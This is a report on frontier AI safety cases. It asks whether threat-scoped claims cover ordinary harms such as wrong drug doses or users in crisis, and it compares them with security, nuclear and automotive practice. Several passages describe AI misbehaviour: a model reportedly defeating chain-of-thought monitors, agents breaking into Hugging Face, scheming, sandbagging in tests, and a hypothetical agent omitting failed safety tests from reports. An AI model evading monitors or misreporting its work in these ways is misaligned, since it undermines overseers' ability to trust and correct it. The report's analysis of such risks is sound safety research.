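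Clymer and colleagues propose a margin of safety to address most of this. The developer tests the model on easier versions of the dangerous task, and if it fails even those, small improvements in tools are unlikely to make it dangerous. Their example of a model with a safe margin is GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. The margin has since shrunk. The *Singapore Consensus* puts open models only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. OpenAI has rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which means no margin remains in that area.

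### For which harms does the reasoning work?

In an illustration with invented figures, a model gets one drug dose in 1,000 wrong. In the worst-case context, it controls an infusion pump without supervision, so every wrong dose goes into a patient. A hospital whose pumps give 1,000 doses a day would average one such error a day, so the model fails the test.

In the tool for discharge letters, the same model drafts the letter and a doctor checks it. If doctors catch 19 out of 20 wrong doses, about one dose in 20,000 is wrong when the letter goes out, and a pharmacist may catch some of those. The result from the pump doesn't help anyone decide whether that error rate is acceptable, which depends on the drugs and on how often doctors make the same mistake unaided.

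A better model would not solve the problem unless it almost never made mistakes. For any ordinary error, there is some setting in which no safeguard would stop it from causing a death. If *C* includes that setting, every current model fails and the test can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. If the developer excludes the setting, it has to say where the boundary of *C* is and make sure that nobody connects the model to a pump. The developer can then claim only that the model is safe under defined conditions, not wherever people use it.

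Some developers already make narrower claims, which don't require a worst case across every possible product. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, cites the model's strong record of refusing dangerous chemistry and biology requests as grounds for releasing it within Meta AI, the company's own assistant.

Worst-case reasoning is sound for a harm that requires a rare ability, when someone has deliberately looked for the most dangerous way to use the model and the model falls well short of that ability even with its safeguards off. The best example is a biological attack aided by a model that is weak in biology and stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can retest it as tools improve. The reasoning becomes less secure as the model gets closer to the capability threshold. Once the model has crossed it, the developer has to argue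 from safeguards, and the number of attempts starts to matter. Worst-case reasoning stops being sound sooner for cyberattacks, because a model can do great damage by multiplying attacks that people already know how to carry out.

Reasoning from the worst-case context is uninformative about harm from ordinary mistakes. For example, whether a wrong dose kills someone depends mostly on who checks it and what happens next, but anyone designing a test to cover every context has to assume that nobody checks.

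## Which harms do threat-scoped arguments leave out?

A threat-scoped argument can leave out a harm because it is too small, unintended, or slow to build up across many users. The harm may also fall mainly on one group, involve two threats that the developer analyses separately, or arise from many AI systems acting together. A developer could close some of these gaps by adding a category to its list, but others come from the conditions a harm must meet to become a category.

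### Harms below the cut-off

Habli and colleagues note that the Grenfell Tower fire, after which the UK construction industry adopted safety cases for high-rise housing, killed 72 people. If a model contributed to a disaster of that size, the death toll would be far below the cut-off of thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But it would exceed the cut-off in the company's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI therefore uses two definitions of severe harm, with financial limits that differ by a factor of more than 100, and it wrote the lower one to comply with the law.

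The phrase "a single incident" can also leave out harms that build up over many smaller incidents. Habli and colleagues cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving car hit in Arizona in 2018, and the pedestrian injuries that led to the suspension of Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023. If such cars killed one person a week, they would kill 52 people in a year, but no single crash would come near the limit. OpenAI's definition is broader than the example that gives this limit, but that example contains the definition's only numbers. Neither case involved a frontier language model, though engineers are already working on putting such models into cars.

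Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lowers the cut-off for some threats by adding Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but less than severe. One applies to a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a smaller chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Another applies to a model that may be able to evade basic oversight. Google has set no such level for cyberattacks or manipulation, though it may add more. These levels extend the argument about a listed threat to less severe harm, but they still leave out harms unrelated to those threats, such as a wrong dose in a discharge letter.

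### Mistakes in ordinary use

Threat models for biology and cybersecurity usually start with an attacker, so they can leave out harms that don't involve one. In a hospital, for example, a patient may be harmed even though everyone involved is trying to help.

Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. One hazard is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers can penalise the model for this during training, but only if someone has told them that it matters. Because the system has a single purpose, a clinician can work out how each of its recommendations might hurt someone. A general-purpose model could get an excellent average score on medical questions without its developer having considered this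 mistake.

People may also rely on a system more than they should. Habli and colleagues warn that human oversight can fail because staff can't see how the system reached its answer, or because they don't feel safe disagreeing with it. In the hospital with the discharge-letter tool, a junior doctor might notice an odd dose in a letter but sign it anyway because the consultant trusts the tool. Testing the model wouldn't reveal this, because the fault is in how the ward works.

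Product-safety specialists use the term "foreseeable misuse" for use that the designer didn't intend but could have predicted. It needn't be malicious. For example, a nurse might type a dosing question into a tool built to draft letters. A frontier developer that thinks of misuse only as criminal will overlook such cases. Ziosi and colleagues say that developers should consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses.

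### Harms that build up, and harms that fall on a few

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

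The estimates describe who was using ChatGPT, but without a comparison group they don't show whether it made things better or worse for these people. Many were presumably in crisis before they opened it, and some may have found it helpful. With this many users, though, even a small fault could harm many people. If a model's replies seriously harmed one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million, a rate invented for this example, that would be 120 people a week and more than 6,000 a year.

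A total in the thousands could satisfy OpenAI's condition on severity. The harm might still fail the condition that it be immediate or impossible to remedy, because the company could notice the pattern after a few weeks and correct the model, though by then the model would have harmed several hundred people. Analysts looking for a sudden catastrophe could easily miss it, since each case would look like a private tragedy with several causes.

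Other harms fall mostly on one group, and an average can hide them. Khlaaf's example is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on non-white skin. If 95% of patients belong to one group, and a classifier is right for 99% of them but only 80% of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 98%. A hospital that saw only the overall figure might buy the classifier, even though it is wrong for one in five patients in the smaller group.

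Threat-scoping only partly explains this omission. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety engineering as concerned with physical harm, environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. A traditional safety case might therefore cover the missed cancers, which injure people, but not a model that ranks job applicants unfairly. For this reason, Habli and colleagues add a separate ethics argument alongside the safety argument, so that developers also have to address privacy and equity and justify any trade-offs.

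### Harms that cross categories or systems

OpenAI considers safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend. This makes each problem easier to analyse, but some arguments that a model is safe from one danger assume that the other is absent. For example, OpenAI suggests that a developer might argue that a model is safe from misalignment because it reliably follows instructions, and the instructions rule out severe harm. But if a malicious user writes the instructions, the model's obedience can help that user cause harm.

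Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, shows how the categories can overlap. The blogger thezvi quotes and discusses its safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching three thresholds: cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight. To catch misuse, Google relies partly on monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to, though it then does worse on hard tasks.

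The combination of misuse and misalignment matters because it can cause safeguards to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter misses 1% of an attacker's requests and a monitor misses 1% of the harmful answers. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If the model hides its reasoning in exactly the cases that slip past the filter, as many as one in 100 could. Someone who assessed the filter in the misuse argument and the monitor in the misalignment argument would have no reason to calculate the joint failure rate.

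OpenAI and Google have both noticed this problem. When a model is High or Critical in any tracked category and testers have found that it is able or inclined to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI requires the case for those safeguards to hold despite that finding. Google assessed the risk of losing control of Argon more broadly. These measures reduce the gap between categories, but they depend on someone discovering the tendency before it causes harm.

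Some harms arise between AI systems. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm belonged to a listed category, cybersecurity, but a threat model with one human attacker and one model would have described it badly. Ordinary mistakes can also spread from one system to the next. Suppose the hospital's tool leaves a drug out of a discharge letter, the family doctor's AI assistant copies the shorter list into the patient's record, and a pharmacy's system cancels the repeat prescription. Three assessors who each examined one product might all miss this, because each would assume that someone had checked the input.

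Each developer can argue that its own model adds an acceptable amount of risk, but none of these arguments establishes that the total risk from all developers is acceptable. Google says its safeguards will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

### Why persuasion is on one list and off another

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. That September, Google DeepMind added much the same danger, which it calls harmful manipulation, to its own.

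OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set a Critical threshold for persuasion. A model would have reached that threshold if it could produce material strong enough to make almost anyone act on certain beliefs, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI dropped the category from its 2025 framework, saying the risks don't fit the framework's criteria and citing its definition of severe harm. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions at the level of whole systems or societies.

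OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. It supports technical standards and state laws that would help people trace where content came from.

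Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be shifting its approach. A stronger objection comes from thezvi, who argues that some aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but that this doesn't excuse the developer from assessing its own model. Biological weapons also require action from governments, laboratories and the companies that sell DNA, and OpenAI still tests its models for that risk.

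Google DeepMind's new category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The full threshold in the April 2026 version also requires that the change reasonably result in extra expected harm "at severe scale". Google calls the threshold exploratory. It accepts that harm from manipulation would probably develop more slowly than harm from some other threats and that society has ways to defend itself, and it treats both points as reasons to avoid expensive security measures for the model's weights. OpenAI requires a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, so the same facts could give it a reason to leave the category out.

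Manipulation returned to one of OpenAI's lists in May 2026, when the Frontier Governance Framework named it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three, but says it is at an early stage in learning how to assess manipulation. The framework's section on manipulation has no capability tiers. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better against influence operations than testing beforehand.

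An influence campaign may consist of thousands of harmless-looking posts, and an investigator would have to see the accounts behind them to recognise it. But this kind of monitoring starts after people have access to the model, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release it.

Researchers can use experiments to measure some of a model's ability to manipulate people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that measured people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group had no AI, one talked to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and one talked to a model without such instructions. The researchers then measured attitudes again and looked at what the participants did. They recorded how well manipulation worked (efficacy) and how readily the model attempted to manipulate people (propensity). Propensity is relevant to ordinary users because a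 model that manipulates people without being instructed to could harm them even if no criminal is involved.

Google's approach to manipulation has the parts of an argument, with a claim, a written threshold, and evidence from experiments. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds poses an acceptable risk in the listed areas, so the claim is that the model stays below the manipulation threshold. The weakest part is the threshold's wording, which doesn't make clear how large a change in belief is "substantial" or how many people it has to affect. A reviewer can ask Google about both points but can't do the same with OpenAI, which has stated no threshold for manipulation.

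Both lists may change again. Argon's safety report still includes manipulation, which was not among the thresholds that Google said it could not rule out. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra still used the three categories from 2025, but the planned revision of the Preparedness Framework could change them. The two companies had much the same evidence about the same kind of technology. Their lists differ because they set different conditions for including a harm, and another company could reasonably set others.

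### When does a fault become a hazard?

A common fault in AI systems is a misspecified goal, where the developer rewards a model for something slightly different from what the developer wants. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it could cost billions of dollars, or involves a foreseeable number of deaths or a superintelligent model that deliberately schemes. They also ask who gets to decide.

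In standard engineering vocabulary, a hazard is any potential source of harm, so a misspecified goal is a hazard from the start. The size of the harm affects the risk, and therefore how much work the hazard deserves. Under a severity cut-off, the developer instead decides first which outcomes are large enough, then looks for faults that could lead to them.

Suppose a developer trains the discharge-letter model on doctors' approval. Doctors approve short, confident letters faster, so the model learns to leave out doubts about a drug. This might injure a few of the hospital's patients a year. Suppose the developer also trains a research agent on its supervisors' approval, and the agent learns to leave out failed safety tests because supervisors approve cleaner reports. Here the same fault could lead to a catastrophe, and the hospital might be the first to notice it. If the developer files the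 hospital's complaint under product quality, it could miss an early warning about the research agent.

A safeguard against a listed threat can worsen an unlisted one. Feakins and colleagues describe how a developer might train a model on people's ratings of its answers to reduce the risk that it helps with weapons. This training can also make the model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In their example, the person responsible for the risk may then decide to accept the extra sycophancy. That decision can be sensible, but nobody making an argument about weapons alone has a reason to record it. Some of the harm would fall on users in a mental health crisis whose false beliefs the model now agrees with.

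Developers do have to limit which harms a safety case covers, though. If every flaw in a general-purpose model had to go through the full process for catastrophic risk, the process would be too slow to be useful. Feakins and colleagues also focus on catastrophic risk in their own worked example. Its top-level goal is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact, and it analyses two hazardous events: help with weapons and deception by the model. So a reader can criticise the narrow scope of these cases and still find it the natural place to start.

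### Unargued and unmanaged are different things

A harm left out of a company's safety case can still get a lot of attention. OpenAI says its wider safety measures deal with many harms below its cut-off. Its safety incident response plan covers more kinds of incident than the law requires it to report. Google says its other responsibility practices address the risks its framework leaves out. Companies also have usage policies, product tests and staff who investigate abuse. An injured patient may also be able to sue.

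Developers with limited resources may well be right to focus on the gravest harms. Suppose a model creates a one in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills ten million people, and its ordinary mistakes kill 100 people a year. The expected death toll from the attack is 1,000 a year, ten times that from the mistakes. But because the attack doesn't happen in most years, a company that learned only from complaints would put all its effort into the mistakes. Society also has more practice with small harms. Hospitals already investigate wrong doses and can correct a procedure after one error, but there may be no second chance after a pandemic.

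These are good reasons to do less work on small harms, but weaker reasons to make no argument about them, since a short argument takes little work. UK safety regulation handles such cases by requiring companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, but it has to explain why it stopped. Effort therefore falls gradually as the risk gets smaller, instead of dropping to nothing at a cut-off.

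A harm that no safety argument covers usually lacks that explanation. When OpenAI reports that it has broken up an influence operation, it shows that its investigators are working, but not how many operations they missed or how many would be too many. A safety argument needs a claim about what is acceptable, a threshold that could prove the claim false, and evidence that bears on the claim.

OpenAI's work on users in crisis was serious safety work on a harm that affects many people, but it did not include an argument that the risk was acceptable. The company consulted more than 170 mental health clinicians, wrote down how its models should respond, and tested them on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated GPT-5 gave acceptable responses 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. These figures support OpenAI's claim that the model had improved, but the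 company published no minimum score for release and no estimate of how often the remaining 9% of responses would hurt someone. The test conversations were deliberately hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower, by an unknown amount.

Google's published results on health questions have a similar gap. Google reports that Argon responds better on physical and mental health, and that its rate of hallucination (plausible but false statements) has fallen by more than two-thirds. Google's policies also forbid medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. According to the model card, the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", which suggests that Google had set a standard the model could have failed. thezvi complains that he often could not tell what the scores in the safety report meant. A hospital using the model to list a patient's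 drugs would have the same difficulty, because it would need to know whether a fall of two-thirds took false statements from 3% of answers to 1%, or from 0.3% to 0.1%.

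## Do threat-scoped claims meet the demand for a defined environment?

Specialists in computer security and nuclear security routinely scope their arguments by threat. They describe an adversary and work out whether the defences would hold, much as a frontier developer does for biological weapons. They still define an environment as well, probably because an argument about a threat needs one.

### Threats and assumptions in computer security

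Suppose a company wants an independent evaluation of its new operating system before offering it to a government. Under Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the evaluation follows a document called a security target. The writer of the security target first draws a boundary around what the evaluators will examine, which may be a whole product or part of one. Everything outside the boundary is the operational environment.

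The writer then lists threats, each combining an agent, a harmful action and an asset. One example is a paid hacker who remotely copies confidential files from a company network. The writer can add the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation, which makes the list much like a frontier developer's threat model. The list can be broader, though, because accidents and users who make honest mistakes also count as threat agents.

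The writer also lists assumptions about the environment, such as that the administrators' consoles are in a restricted area, that users don't write down their passwords, or that the product never connects to an untrusted network. Under Common Criteria, writers typically also assume that administrators always follow the policies in the security target. If a buyer's site doesn't meet the assumptions, the product may not provide all its protections there.

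Finally, the writer divides the work of countering the threats between the product and its environment. At least one security objective has to address each threat, and the writer has to explain why the objectives are enough. The buyer has to meet some of these objectives. For example, the operating system may be secure only if untrusted networks can reach it solely through one file-transfer protocol, in which case the buyer has to set up a firewall that blocks all other traffic from those networks.

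Evaluators examine the product and assume its environment is as described. They look for unrealistic assumptions about the environment but don't test any of them, partly because of the cost and partly because someone may already have evaluated components such as the firewall separately. They therefore conclude only that the product counters the listed threats if the environment matches the description. A buyer can read that description and check it against their own environment.

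Common Criteria allows a protection profile, which sets requirements for a type of product, to contain no assumptions. But leaving out an assumption makes a claim harder to support. If the writer can't assume that the room is locked, something else has to stop an intruder who sits down at the keyboard. Similarly, a developer making an inability argument assumes very little about users or products, so it has to show that the model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting.

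Common Criteria also allows assumptions only about the environment, not about the product's own behaviour, because the evaluation exists to check that behaviour. This would be awkward for a frontier developer that assumes its model isn't deliberately doing badly in tests. That assumption is about the product, so the developer would have to support it with evidence.

### A known adversary at a known site

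In nuclear security, the equivalent of a threat model is a design basis threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) defines this as a description of the intentions and capabilities of the adversaries that a country's nuclear facilities and materials need protection against. The guide is for regulators, facility operators and companies that transport radioactive material, among others.

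Suppose the description specifies five armed intruders with cutting tools. At one site, they need 12 minutes to get from the first alarm to the vault, and the guards arrive in 8 minutes. Another site has the same doors, but its guards take 20 minutes. The adversary is the same at both sites, but only the guards at the first arrive in time to stop the theft.

Operators therefore have to watch for changes in both the threat and the site. The Nuclear Institute, a UK professional body, advises them to repeat their vulnerability assessment if the design basis threat changes or the site undergoes a major modification. Frontier developers do revise their threat models, and OpenAI treats a significant new feature as a reason to revisit its reports. But if a hospital connects a model to its prescribing system, the developer may never find out that the "site" has changed.

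Nuclear operators also write safety cases for accidents, such as a loss of cooling, so nobody relies on the design basis threat alone to show that a reactor is safe. For many uses of a frontier model, however, the threat-scoped argument is the only formal safety argument.

In both fields, specialists use the threat to decide what to defend against, and they still need the setting to decide whether the defence is good enough.

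### An outside review of DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) examines that argument as safety engineers would. Stephen Barrett also led the earlier work on confidence in the cyber inability template. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

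The top-level claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y", so it has a place for the setting, but the reviewers couldn't establish what X and Y were. DeepMind described Y as "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own staff or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail. The reviewers also found no details of which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or under what oversight.

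X could be the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory, guardrails and supporting software. To have something definite to review, the team wrote its own description of the system, with 11 components ranging from the person who sets the task to the process for responding to incidents. By the team's account, DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model itself. The other ten matter because a model can learn about its situation from the documents it retrieves, the tools it uses and its memory of earlier work. A model that shows little awareness of its situation in a short test might show much more after a month of use.

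The reviewers also found no definition of "severe harm". In other work, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues think the writer of a safety case still has to choose a threshold, because nobody can review the claim without one. They defined severe harm as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

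With so much undefined, the reviewers found it hard to judge how strong the case needed to be. DeepMind had not rated severity, exposure or controllability, so the reviewers did it themselves. Severity was high, because DeepMind was writing about severe harm. Controllability was uncertain. Exposure would be high if staff across Google used the model, and presumably lower if only a few research teams did. The reviewers concluded that the case needed very rigorous support, but that conclusion relies on the broader reading of "internal".

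The review's most interesting objection is to one of DeepMind's premises, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind used this premise to argue that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers offered two counterexamples:

- In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimate that the reviewers cite puts the cost to the UK economy at up to £2.3 billion.
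- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike failure meets their definition. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, whereas its argument is about sabotage. But if a bad update can get past ordinary checks by mistake, a saboteur might get one past them on purpose, without exceptional stealth. The reviewers argue that access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary controls were what mattered in both cases. Whether Gemini could do something similar would depend on whether its deployment gave it that kind of access.

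Another difficulty is that DeepMind's inability argument relies partly on people catching the model. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, that makes it at least partly a control argument, which holds only where the controls are in place. Reviewers would need to know who checks the model's work, how much of it they see and how quickly they can intervene. Barrett and colleagues add that an AI system can produce more output than people can realistically review, so a level of oversight that works for employees may not work for a model.

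DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. It set no measurable conditions that would end the case sooner, even though developers are working to improve some of the abilities in question. For example, an assistant that understands its situation is more useful but may also be better at scheming. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind assumed, without proof, that the model wasn't holding back in tests. Common Criteria rules out this kind of assumption about a product.

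The review also has limits. The team deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's bias towards its own conclusion. It saw only published documents, so DeepMind may have some of the missing descriptions internally. Google cited the case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had influenced the decision to deploy the model. They judged the case by the standard for such a decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it mainly as research. They also praised it as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications, and said the gaps reflect the state of the field.

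### The safety engineers' wider critique

Feakins and colleagues make a broader complaint about frontier safety cases. The researchers who introduced these cases justified them partly by pointing to the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue, fairly, that this justification fails if frontier developers adopt the name without the methods.

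Feakins and colleagues are mainly concerned with when a safety case is made. Safety engineers start by defining the system and its context, identify hazards, and keep the case up to date until the system goes out of service. Frontier safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model, and tend to rest on tests that found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Manufacturers also test how engines withstand bird strikes, but those tests are only one part of the safety argument. For a frontier model, an equivalent early decision might be to filter material about weapons out of the training data.

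They also object to a proposal to write separate safety cases for separate stages, such as the first phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's more recent plan to review a model before each new stage partly addresses the complaint about timing, but this objection could apply to it too.

Feakins and colleagues also find problems in how frontier authors build their arguments. For instance, the cyber inability template links evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They report that none of the frontier safety case work they list had been formally peer reviewed. They worry about "paper safety", where a company produces a document mainly to approve a decision it has already made.

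The capability levels that companies such as DeepMind set have been proposed as a possible equivalent of safety integrity levels. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because engineers set an integrity level for a known setting, while developers set a capability level before they know where people will use the model. Staff can therefore use a capability level to decide when to add protection, but not to determine how reliable that protection has to be in a particular hospital.

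The worked example in Feakins and colleagues' paper has the same scope as the safety cases they criticise. It starts from catastrophic impact and branches into deception by the model and help with weapons, and the argument under each branch covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They drew the example in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming safety arguments that lets a writer attach a statement of context to any goal. In the appendix, they mention "assertions which include defined terms" alongside the top-level goal, but their explanation doesn't describe a particular product, group of users or site.

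Feakins and colleagues offered the example as a basic illustration and built it from existing frontier sketches, so it may simply have taken its scope from them. Its three stages do let a reviewer ask which controls apply before the public has access. But the paper doesn't show what a frontier safety case would look like with a fully specified operating environment.

### Is safety a property of the model?

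The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further than either group of reviewers. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether an AI system is safe is meaningless without specifying a context. If they are right, a threat-scoped claim meant to hold everywhere often treats safety as a property of the model when it depends on the context.

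Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, where an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to read the attached file, as ordinary work emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which is never shown to the model that wrote the email. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails. They therefore want most defences to be where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

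They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of what an attacker would need to ask concerns general laboratory work, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They accept that some outputs are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as child sexual abuse material. They make the argument mainly about misuse and think it is weaker for accidents and bias.

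Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements favouring either don't help. For example, *Position* (2026), a paper about controlling what models can do, lists filtering training data and training a model to unlearn something as alternatives to filters around the finished system. If a developer keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, the hospital, the insurer and the public chat service all get a model without it.

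A stronger reply is that some abilities are dangerous almost no matter who the users are. Suppose a model could shut down a city's water supply in response to a one-sentence request. If one user in a million wanted to do that, a service with 500 million users would have 500 of them. The developer could decide against offering that ability to the public without knowing which product those people used or what everyone else was doing. Context matters a great deal, however, for an ability like writing persuasive emails, which nearly everyone wants for harmless reasons.

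OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra suggests that this situation may not be far away. Even so, Astra completed far more exploit requests in tests with the access OpenAI gives vetted professionals than with standard safeguards. The model had the ability in both cases, but how dangerous it was depended on who could use it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fairly well, because vetting takes place outside the model.

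The evidence from biology counts partly against them. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused most of the dangerous requests and allowed nearly all the harmless ones. So the wording of a request is often enough to tell the two apart, and developers have a better option than refusing all bioengineering requests. But such a test counts a request as harmful only if the testers recognise it as harmful. An attacker who asked only ordinary laboratory questions could get help without making the results look any worse.

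The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor still want testers to find out what attackers could do with the latest models, so that others have time to prepare defences. A capability threshold can provide this early warning. It can also support a claim about one threat if the model is far below the threshold.

Even a claim that a model is too weak to cause harm has to describe something outside the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends including details such as who the actor is, what that person can already do, which obstacle the model removes, and which physical constraints and human interventions remain. It also warns that a model's performance varies substantially with its tools, the time available and the user's expertise. A threat-scoped claim with all those details would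 be close to a security target, but it would still need to specify which conditions each customer has to maintain.

### How well threat-scoped claims do each job

The table below rates threat-scoped claims published by developers and researchers on each of the five jobs for which safety engineers use a defined operating environment. The ratings are this report's own judgement. "Good" means the claim does the job about as well as a defined environment would, "partial" means it does some of the job, and "poor" means it does little of it.

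Developers could improve some of these ratings by documenting more. DeepMind could have specified which teams "internal deployment" included, and any developer could list the conditions customers must maintain for its argument to hold. Estimating how many people are exposed to a hazard, and how often they could avoid the harm, would take new research. Better documentation can't do much about harms outside the chosen threat, because the developer left them out to make the claim manageable.

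| Job | Rating | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the hazards | Partial | Analysts look for routes to one harm, including routes that cross several products. They don't look for other harms, such as a wrong dose in a discharge letter. |
| Working out how far to reduce each risk | Poor | Company frameworks usually say how severe a harm has to be, but published cases seldom estimate exposure or controllability. The example safeguard case does estimate the number of attempts, with very uncertain figures. |
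| Showing testers which conditions to reproduce | Good for deliberate misuse, poor for scheming | An attacker's skill, budget and tools tell testers what to reproduce. In DeepMind's scheming case, Barrett and colleagues found tests of the language model without the tools, memory and people around it. |
| Showing where the claim stops holding | Partial | Developers usually name the model version and sometimes set an expiry date. They are less precise about tools, access and permitted uses. |
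| Agreeing who keeps the assumptions true | Poor | Developers describe their own duties, such as monitoring and updating safeguards. They rarely list what the argument requires of deployers, as the writer of a security target does for buyers. |

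## How can model developers and deployers divide the argument?

Makers of cars and trains often buy parts from suppliers who don't know exactly where the parts will be used. The supplier argues that the part is safe under stated conditions. The buyer argues that its own product meets those conditions and is safe as a whole. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), frontier developers and deployers could divide the argument the same way, but developers don't yet offer customers a safety case for their half.

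### Parts with no fixed use

Carmakers call a part of this kind a safety element out of context. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, by the chip manufacturer Microchip, defines it as a safety-related element "not developed in the context of a specific item". In ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, an item is roughly the vehicle function that engineers are assuring, such as braking. ISO (2012) already included a chapter on such elements in its guidance to the standard.

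Suppose a supplier designs a chip that could go into a brake controller or a power-steering unit. With no specific car to analyse, the supplier assumes what the chip will have to do and how reliable it must be. It also assumes that the rest of the car will provide some safeguards, such as a separate circuit that cuts the power if the chip stops responding. The supplier designs and tests the chip against these assumed requirements, then hands over the list of assumptions with the evidence.

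The integrator, the company that builds the chip into something larger, compares the list of assumptions with its own design. Microchip tells integrators to verify and fulfil every assumption. Renesas, another chip manufacturer, says engineers start an impact analysis when an assumption doesn't fit the new context. They work out what the mismatch affects, and then someone has to change the part, change the car or show the difference is harmless.

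The supplier and the integrator can still disagree about many things. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes problems with the approach in a typical supply chain, where the carmaker, its suppliers and the chip manufacturer must divide the safety work.

McDermid and colleagues give the example of a flat electric motor for cars, from their own advisory work. A carmaker might put one in each wheel, use one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels, with either a single motor on the axle or one per wheel. They found that covering all these layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design. The same fault creates a different hazard in each layout, and the supplier has to deal with every one. If a motor in one wheel cuts out, the car may pull to one side, but if the car's only motor, on the rear axle, cuts out, the car loses all its drive.

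A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, and its job is less clearly defined. A chip supplier can promise a response within a stated time, but a model developer can't specify in advance a correct response to every possible text.

### Three safety cases for one level crossing

Railway signalling engineers reduce this problem by adding a level between the part and its final use. Their European standard is EN 50129, published in Britain as BSI's *Railway Application* (2026). The new edition came out in May 2026, and countries have until May 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

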